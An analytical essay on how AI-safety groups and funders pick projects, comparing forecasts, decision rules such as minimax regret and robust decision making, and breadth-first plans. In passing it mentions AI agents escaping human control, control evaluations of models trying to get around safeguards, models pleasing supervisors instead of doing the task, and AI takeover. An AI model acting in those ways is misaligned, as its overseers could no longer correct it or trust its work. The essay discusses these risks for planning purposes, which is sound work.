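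Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will want a halt in the next few years, and that a successful halt would add 20 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. Suppose also that a halt would succeed 60% of the time if the off switch is ready, but 10% of the time if governments have to improvise. Building the switch then adds 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) × 20, or two percentage points, to the chance of survival. Someone who puts the chance that governments will want a halt at only 2% would value the same work at 0.2 points.

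There may not be long to build it. Monitoring is feasible now partly because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and MIRI warns in its summary that monitoring would become much harder if the supply chain expanded. In a recent memo, MIRI also argues that AI agents will probably soon be able to operate outside human control, so nobody could simply shut them down.

The comparison assumes that countries cooperate, which favours the halt. A halt that some countries secretly broke could be worse than a cautious national project. To rank the four scenarios as goals, Barnett and Scher would also need to estimate how likely each is and by how much extra work would raise that likelihood.

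Critics also worry that a body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could become oppressive. MIRI replies in its summary that any safe path gives fewer people control over AI, and that this is less dangerous if countries build the off switch together than if one country wins the race and then imposes a halt. MIRI has also compiled official statements showing that China has been willing to discuss AI governance since at least 2017. These are encouraging signs that China might take part, but accepting inspections would be a much larger step than talking.

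### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and described three scenarios with a role for the company in each. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already nearly good enough, so Anthropic would help spread the benefits and deal with problems such as misuse. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, so Anthropic would find and share safe ways to train powerful systems.

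In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, and to warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous systems from being built. If the problem were only nearly unsolvable, the company might instead support a halt while safety research continued.

Anthropic aimed most of its work at the intermediate scenario because it expected safety research to make the biggest difference there. This is a version of weighting by impact, although the company attached no probabilities to the scenarios. It also promised to act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

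That evidence may be hard to get. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful systems existed. If a system is equally likely to pass a safety test in either case, passing is not evidence for the optimistic scenario.

Critics objected that the strategy depends on building the most capable models, which could be disastrous in the pessimistic scenario. In an online discussion of the essay, an Anthropic employee said that opinions inside the company varied widely, and that even a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying. A critic replied that those odds were far too high for a company to be speeding up the AI race. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many dangers appear only in large models, so researchers need such models to study them. It also said it had held back its first Claude model in 2022 and released it only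 after the gap with other public systems had narrowed. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* described the company as one of the fastest-moving at the frontier.

### What Anthropic says now

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a new set of possible futures, which differ in how fast AI improves rather than in how hard it is to make AI safe. The company thinks progress is unlikely to stall and worries more about futures in which AI does most or all of the work of building its successors. It also said the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. But it warned that if only one company stopped, rivals would race ahead, according to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

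The essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor supervision and ideal training. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. This is a reason to be more hopeful than MIRI was in 2024 that technical safety research can keep up. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

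Amodei went further on 30 November, when Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first.

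Amodei also wrote that it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This places the company outside the pessimistic scenario but leaves open where it is in the rest of the range. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence ruled this out. Amodei's promise would be easier to trust if the company stated in advance what evidence would make it stop.

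The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. If so, it could stop completely for six weeks and still make almost 1.8 times last year's progress over 12 months. Anthropic says governments have to slow everyone down. Amodei wants laws that block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. He also wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

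Other critics think the alarm is exaggerated. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the paper is right, slowing AI development gives up benefits to prevent something that wouldn't have happened.

### Funders that spread their money

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money has come from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has no official p(doom). Joe Carlsmith, who worked there at the time, estimated in a 2021 report that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

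In February 2025 the funder invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It planned to spend about $40 million within five months, and more if it received enough good applications. That suggests a lack of good projects limited its spending more than a lack of money did. If so, training another capable researcher may be worth more than another donation.

The 21 areas rest on different assumptions about what will go wrong. Control evaluations, for example, test whether safeguards would still work if a model was trying to get around them, so they could help even if nobody learns how to make models trustworthy. Other areas are about finding ways to read a model's internal workings. One is for "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, which may be the only technical work that matters if MIRI is right about how hard alignment is.

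The alignment researcher John Wentworth had argued a month earlier that control research focuses on the wrong danger. He thinks early AI systems are less likely to attack their makers than to produce convincing but wrong safety research, which people then rely on when they build stronger systems. The funder's list partly covers this, because it includes research on models that learn to please human supervisors instead of doing the task well.

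The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, uses marginal impact more directly. Its advisers estimate how the value of giving each applicant another dollar falls as that applicant receives more. A computer then simulates the advisers handing out the money a little at a time, always to the applicant for whom they value the next dollar most. An excellent organisation that already has enough money can therefore receive less than a weaker one that has none.

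The fund offered to match the first $1.6 million that other donors gave MIRI in its 2025 fundraiser. They gave $1.8 million, so the last $200,000 was unmatched. The matched gifts were worth double to MIRI only if the fund wouldn't have given it the money anyway.

### Groups that would begin elsewhere

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how organisations use automated decisions, thinks the debate has the wrong focus. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think both extreme optimists and extreme pessimists distract from questions of responsibility. They would start by making the people who develop and use AI answer for its effects.

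Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case against pessimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for people to stay in control without drastic measures. They would fund resilience measures, such as better computer security, and avoid concentrating AI in a few hands because they think that would make society more fragile. Their expectation of slow change is harder to defend now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, although a software company's use of its own product is weak evidence of how fast courts or hospitals will change.

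Pessimists can reply that nobody can be held accountable after an extinction, so rules that work by punishing harm afterwards will fail in the case that matters most to them. But the two sides propose some of the same measures. Independent evaluators inside AI companies, which Amodei wants for the sake of safety, would also help establish who was responsible for a harm. A funder who can't decide between the two views could start with projects that serve both.

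Some groups choose different work because they have a different worst case in mind. *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* describes research on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, which the centre fears could cause suffering on an enormous scale. Forethought seeks $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* for work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and the governance of space. Much of this work concerns what the future will be like if humanity survives, so a better estimate of the chance of survival wouldn't be enough to decide whether to fund it.

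### How much the forecasts explain

Different estimates of the chance of survival explain less of this spending than one might expect. On the success curve, a small step of progress adds 32 times as much to the chance of survival when that chance is 80% as when it is 0.5%. But this multiplier is the same for every project that aims to prevent extinction. It therefore affects whether a donor should prefer AI safety to malaria nets, but doesn't explain why MIRI pays for outreach while Coefficient Giving pays for technical research.

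MIRI's forecast was bleak both before and after it changed strategy, and Bourgon said that things looked only a little less bleak than a year earlier. But its view of what people could still influence had changed, and it had less hope for alignment research and more for governments. Moskovitz has funded both kinds of work, which makes sense if he is unsure which will succeed.

The two explanations overlap, since MIRI's forecast is so low partly because it thinks technical research will fail. Each organisation's position also affects its choices. Anthropic has the powerful models that some safety research requires, and it has just raised $81 billion from investors who expect it to keep building them. MIRI has neither the models nor that incentive, but it depends on donors who share its alarm.

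The forecast matters most in deciding whether to halt AI development altogether. Two people could agree that a strict halt would leave humanity with only a 60% chance of survival, because some countries might cheat, and still want opposite policies. Someone who expects a 1% chance without the halt would see it as a gain of 59 percentage points, while someone who expects 80% would see it as a loss of 20.

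But they could both support building the means to halt. Suppose the optimist's 80% is an average over an easy world, which is 80% likely and has a 97.5% chance of survival, and a hard world, which is 20% likely and has a 10% chance of survival. If tests could reveal the hard world in time, governments could halt only there, and the overall chance of survival would rise from 80% to 90%. If the tests missed the hard world half the time, the gain would be five points instead of ten. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look safe until it was too late. In 2026 Amodei joined chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Such tools would be close to what MIRI calls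 an off switch, though nobody has shown that MIRI's campaign led to the request.

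## Testing the decision procedures on one case

An organisation's budget doesn't show whether its choices came from its forecast or its method of comparing projects. An invented case can separate the two by keeping the forecast the same and changing the method.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90% chance that we live in a hard world, where preventing an AI catastrophe is so difficult that humanity has a 1% chance of survival. The funder thinks there is a 10% chance that we live in a moderate world, where the chance of survival is 40%. The funder can afford only one of three equally expensive projects. Project A trains people to evaluate AI systems, which helps a little in either world. Project B improves safety methods that work only in the moderate world. Project C is a drastic campaign that helps in the hard world but disrupts useful work in the moderate one.

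| | Survival if hard | Survival if moderate | Overall survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 1% | 40% | 4.9% | – |
| A | 2% | 44% | 6.2% | 1.3 points |
| B | 1% | 55% | 6.4% | 1.5 points |
| C | 4% | 30% | 6.6% | 1.7 points |

### Where each rule leads

| Rule for choosing | Pick | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected survival | C | Neither, if the estimates are good |
| Highest average log-odds | C, then A | False optimism |
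| Plan only for the likeliest world | C | Paralysis |
| Plan only for the moderate world | B | False optimism |
| Smallest possible regret (minimax regret) | B | False optimism, if the list includes far-fetched worlds |
| Best worst-case survival (maximin) | C | Paralysis |
| Best worst-case change | A | Paralysis |
| Fund only plans that bring overall survival to 10% | None | Paralysis |

Weighting each world by impact leads to C, the same answer as expected survival. Several other rules also lead to C, but for worse reasons.

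In log-odds, C adds about two bits in the hard world and takes away 0.6 in the moderate one, for an average gain of 1.8 bits. C raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 4.9% to 6.6%, which is a gain of less than half a bit, whereas a gain of 1.8 bits would more than triple the odds. Averaging log-odds therefore overstates the progress from C about fourfold. It also puts A far ahead of B, by 0.94 bits to 0.09, although B adds more to the chance of survival.

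A funder who plans only for the hard world doesn't notice that C would subtract ten points in the moderate world. This funder also thinks B is useless, and would do nothing if B were the only project available. A funder who plans only for the moderate world picks B and expects it to add 15 points, ten times its average gain.

The 10% rule leads most directly to giving up. Even if the funder could afford all three projects and their effects simply added up, the chance of survival would be 9.4%, so the funder would have to reject a package that nearly doubles humanity's odds. If the chance had started at 9%, the same rule would allow a project that added a single percentage point. A minimum can make sense for a company that goes bankrupt unless a product succeeds, but the funder's money improves the odds whether or not they reach 10%.

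### Worst cases and regret

Some people don't trust themselves to put probabilities on the worlds at all. For them, decision theorists have proposed rules that use only a list of possible worlds and the result of each action in each world. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the two best-known rules, maximin and minimax regret. Let w(c, s) be how well things go if someone takes action c and the true state of the world is s. Maximin means choosing the action whose worst result is best:

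max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)]

If w is humanity's chance of survival, the worst results are 2% for A, 1% for B and 4% for C, so maximin leads to C. If w is instead the change the project makes to that chance, the worst results are a gain of one percentage point for A, no change for B and a loss of ten points for C, so the same rule leads to A. The funder has to decide whether to care about the worst outcome for humanity or the worst result of their own spending.

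*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", and that in some medical decisions a doctor who follows it will ignore a trial's results, whatever they are. Maximin is especially bad for people who expect catastrophe. Suppose the funder adds a third world to the list, in which nobody can prevent extinction. Every project then has a worst case of 0% survival and a worst-case change of zero or less, so neither version of the rule gives the funder a reason to spend anything.

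Minimax regret avoids this problem. The regret of an action in a given world is how far it falls short of the best action for that world, and the rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

min over c of [max over s of (max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s))]

Here d stands for each available action in turn. Project C is best in the hard world, where it adds three points, and project B is best in the moderate world, where it adds 15 points.

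| | Regret if hard | Regret if moderate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| A | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 25 | 25 |

B has the smallest maximum. A world where nothing helps doesn't change this, because every action has zero regret there.

Critics of minimax regret object that adding a project can change the choice between the others even if the rule rejects the new one. Suppose someone proposes a fourth project that would raise survival to 13% in the hard world but lower it to zero in the moderate one. Its largest regret is 55 points, so the rule rejects it. But B now falls 12 points short in the hard world, while A's largest regret is still 11, so the funder switches from B to A. Someone maximising expected survival would take the new project. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that when a single action minimises the largest regret,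 no other action can be at least as good in every world and better in one. That is true, but it doesn't help the funder choose between A, B and C, because none of them is ruled out in this way.

A more serious problem for this funder is that the rule ignores how likely the worlds are. It would lead to B even if the moderate world had a one-in-a-million chance. Manski proposes the rule for planners who can't credibly state any probabilities, and he insists that they list only credible worlds. Someone who expects catastrophe can nearly always imagine a world in which their favourite project would do enormous good. If they list that world, the regret of not choosing the project there can determine the choice.

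### How fragile the best answer is

C's lead in expected survival depends on the 10% probability assigned to the moderate world. If that probability is m, project B adds 15m points on average, and project C adds 3(1 − m) − 10m, or 3 − 13m. These are equal when m = 3/28, so B is better whenever m is above about 10.7%.

| Belief in the moderate world | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
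| 5% | 1.15 | 0.75 | 2.35 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 15% | 1.45 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 1.90 | 4.50 | −0.90 |

Nobody can give good reasons for believing 10% rather than 11%. The ranking is just as sensitive to the estimates of what the projects would achieve, since C would also stop ranking first if it raised survival in the hard world to 3.7% instead of 4%. A doesn't have the highest expected gain at any probability.

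The mistakes also differ in size. If the right belief is 5%, choosing B instead of C loses 1.6 points. If it is 30%, choosing C instead of B loses 5.4 points and leaves humanity worse off than doing nothing.

Robust decision making is a method for choices like this one. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), from the American research institute RAND, sets it out for use under "deep uncertainty", when people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. People using the method look for a robust strategy, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best strategy under one forecast.

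A computer calculates how each strategy would perform in hundreds to millions of scenarios. People look for the scenarios where a promising strategy fails, change the strategy and test it again. The strategies that survive are usually adaptive, meaning that people revise them as they learn more. In RAND's demonstration, on economic growth and the environment, the best-performing strategy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to reach them, within a limit on costs. It performed well under four sets of values. The researchers then asked colleagues to invent surprises that might make it fail. Finally, they described the bet a government would make by ignoring the few futures in which the strategy still failed.

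The funder can do a small version of this by hand. If any probability from 5% to 30% for the moderate world seems defensible, B is the best project across more than three quarters of that range and close to the best in the rest. Two advisers who put the probability at 12% and 40% can agree on B without resolving their disagreement. If the defensible range were 2% to 10%, C would be best throughout, so the funder still has to justify the range.

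Someone whose range of beliefs really averages 10% should still expect C to do slightly better, so this check doesn't show that maximising expected survival is a mistake. But it does show how little support there is for preferring C, and where better evidence could change the decision. The check carries no particular risk of false optimism. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) presents the method as a way for leaders to avoid being paralysed by uncertainty. It would cause paralysis only if the funder refused to act until some project came first under every belief.

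Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the timing of human-level AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They recommend that governments start with investments that would be useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, rather than policies that make sense on only one timeline, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs. They also warn against preparing only for the most alarming scenario, because the argument that being unprepared would be worse can justify almost any amount of spending. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to prioritize measures that would avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

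An investment is robust only across the futures someone has tested it against. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations wouldn't be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as several prominent forecasters now expect. For someone who takes those forecasts seriously, creating a new government testing institute is a bet that AI will progress more slowly than forecast.

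### Backing several projects at once

If the funder can split the money between projects instead of choosing one, and half the money buys half the effect, maximising expected survival still means giving everything to C, because any other split lowers the average.

But most projects have diminishing returns. Suppose half the money buys 70% of a project's effects, good and bad. Splitting the budget between B and C then adds 0.7 × (1.5 + 1.7), or 2.2 points, compared with 1.7 for C alone. The split is also much less sensitive to the funder's beliefs. It adds 2.2 points if the chance of the moderate world is 5% and 2.4 if it is 20%, because B gains about as much as C loses as the chance rises. This assumes that the projects don't interfere with each other. C could ruin B, for example, if it made companies stop cooperating with safety researchers.

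This reason for diversifying applies to a large funder or to the field as a whole. $1,000 is too little to use up the best opportunities in any project, so a donor with that amount should normally give it all to the project where an extra dollar would do the most good.

Minimax regret can favour a split even without diminishing returns. Manski shows this for a planner who can give some patients one treatment and the rest another, which balances the harm from being wrong about either. Under this rule, the funder would put 89% of the money into B and 11% into C, reducing the largest possible regret from 3 points to 2.7. The improvement is small because C is so harmful in the moderate world.

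### Chains of steps and independent measures

Projects can also compensate for each other's failures. In *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Michael Dickens calls a plan depth-first if every step has to work, and breadth-first if it combines measures that depend on different conditions.

Suppose a plan has n steps, each with a chance s of working if the earlier ones did. The plan succeeds with probability sⁿ. If any one of k independent measures would be enough, and each has a chance p of working, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A plan with five steps that each have an 80% chance succeeds 33% of the time. At least one of four independent measures succeeds 34% of the time, slightly more often than the plan, even if each measure has only a 10% chance.

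The difference is larger for someone deciding what to add. Making one step of the plan ten percentage points more likely to work raises the chance of success by 4.1 points, which is ten points multiplied by the chance that all the other steps work. Adding a fifth measure with a 10% chance of working raises it by 6.6 points, which is ten points multiplied by the chance that the other four all fail.

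This gap widens under more pessimistic estimates. If each of the plan's steps had only a 40% chance, improving one of them by ten points would add about 0.3 points, because the other steps would probably fail. The new measure would add 9.2 points if the four existing measures had only a 2% chance each, because they would probably all fail. People who expect most efforts to fail therefore have the strongest reason to look for independent measures, if such measures exist.

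The measures also have to fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four still has a 10% chance of working overall, but there is a 50% chance of a surprise that would defeat all four. The chance that at least one works falls from 34% to 30%, and the five-step plan is better. Someone who multiplies the failure rates of ten projects without asking what could defeat several of them at once will overestimate the chance that at least one succeeds.

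Dickens wants breadth inside each part of a plan too, but thinks it matters most at the top level, where the alternatives cover the most probability. One part of Google's 2025 plan already has some breadth. It uses AI to help with alignment research, which could work if that AI is trustworthy, if people can easily spot when it isn't, or if they can use it safely either way. Dickens considers Barnett and Scher's comparison of four ways for governments to respond the broadest published plan. He would like AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and he would like governments to require them to plan for a list of different futures, such as slow and fast progress.

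He also suggests concentrating on the paths that depend on the fewest conditions, though he notes that the real test is the chance that all of a path's conditions hold. A path with two unlikely conditions can be less likely to work than one with five likely conditions.

### A playbook instead of a plan

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky questions whether people need a complete plan. He thinks the word "plan" suits a project like starting a company, which certainly won't happen unless someone reaches several goals. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even without much more effort, so he prefers a playbook. Each measure in a playbook helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well, even if people neglect the others.

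| Measure | What a small success could do | What a big success could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Train AI with fewer chances to profit from deception, or catch one system deceiving its makers | Provide a cheap method that works even on vastly superhuman systems |
| Standards and monitoring | Get companies to move more carefully, even under loose, voluntary rules | Lead governments to enforce strict rules internationally |
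| A careful AI company | Pay for safety research and set practices that rivals copy | Gain a lead of several months to use AI for safety research |
| Information security | Make it harder for foreign governments to steal powerful AI | Perhaps contain a misaligned AI, which he calls far-fetched |

The playbook makes it easy to begin because researchers don't have to know how the whole problem will be solved. Karnofsky thinks most people can reasonably choose the measure that suits their skills. Someone who refuses to act without a complete plan may do nothing for years.

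Pessimists who think only a complete plan could help would be right if survival required all four measures to succeed. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all four succeeding would be 1 in 10,000, and anyone proud of progress on one would be too optimistic. The disagreement is partly about whether one success can be enough, which you can't tell from someone's p(doom).

The measures aren't independent either. Better security helps a careful company keep its lead, but Karnofsky admits that standards could slow careful companies while reckless ones overtake them. He calls helping an AI company the trickiest measure, with the most potential for harm. He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Like project C, helping an AI company could lower the chance of survival in a world that would otherwise have gone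 well, so it needs to pass the break-even rule for gambles before anyone adds it to the other measures.

### Wanting to be the one who makes the difference

A is the best of the three projects for someone who wants to be certain their own money will help. It adds at least one point in either world, while B may achieve nothing and C may do harm. Wanting that certainty is natural, but choosing projects by it can leave humanity worse off.

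Suppose five funders face the same choice, and the projects' effects simply add up. If each insists on a guaranteed contribution, all five choose A, and the chance of survival rises to 6% in the hard world and 60% in the moderate one. If three chose B and two chose C instead, it would be higher in both worlds, at 7% and 65%, although some of the funders would achieve nothing or do harm.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem is general. In one example, two people each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will work. If both people take the risk, they are certain to save four lives between them and do no harm. But if each dislikes risk in their own results, both may choose the safe project,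 which also saves four lives in total but does the harm twice.

The same preference can mislead someone acting alone. Suppose the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One project adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 39 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 39. The second project is better for the world, because an even chance of 10 or 39 is better than an even chance of 10 or 20. But someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of what they add will prefer the first, which guarantees them a contribution.

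Greaves and colleagues think many donors reason this way when they spread their money among charities, or avoid work on extinction because any one donation will almost certainly achieve nothing. Such donors often say they are being cautious, but they are being cautious about whether their own donations make a difference. A person who was cautious about the world's future might have more reason to work on preventing extinction, because it would be the worst result for the world.

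Some people also ignore very small probabilities. Greaves and colleagues point out that when donors do this with extinction risk, the small probability is usually the chance that their own donation makes the difference, not the chance of extinction. The funder with three projects might decide to ignore any gain below two percentage points and reject them all. Twenty funders who each turned down a separate one-point gain could together give up as much as 20 points. A lower limit makes more sense for estimates too small to distinguish from zero, such as the one chance in a trillion trillion in Greaves and colleagues' example.

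Someone who wants to make the largest expected difference will choose C, as will someone who wants the highest expected chance of survival, because the 4.9% starting point is the same for every option and cancels out. Wanting to make a difference becomes a problem when people also want their contribution to be certain or visible, or to be theirs rather than someone else's. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, a woman rushes to rescue a drowning child before a better rescuer can reach the water. A researcher who starts a new organisation when an existing one could do the same work better makes a similar mistake.

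Greaves and colleagues don't conclude that such desires are always wrong. They suggest that people may want a more meaningful life, which is different from wanting the world to go better. They also admit that someone could reject their argument about groups, and that the problem disappears within a group whose members care about what they achieve together. For the five funders, that would mean treating their money as one budget and sharing the credit, so nobody would need to avoid B or C to protect their own record.
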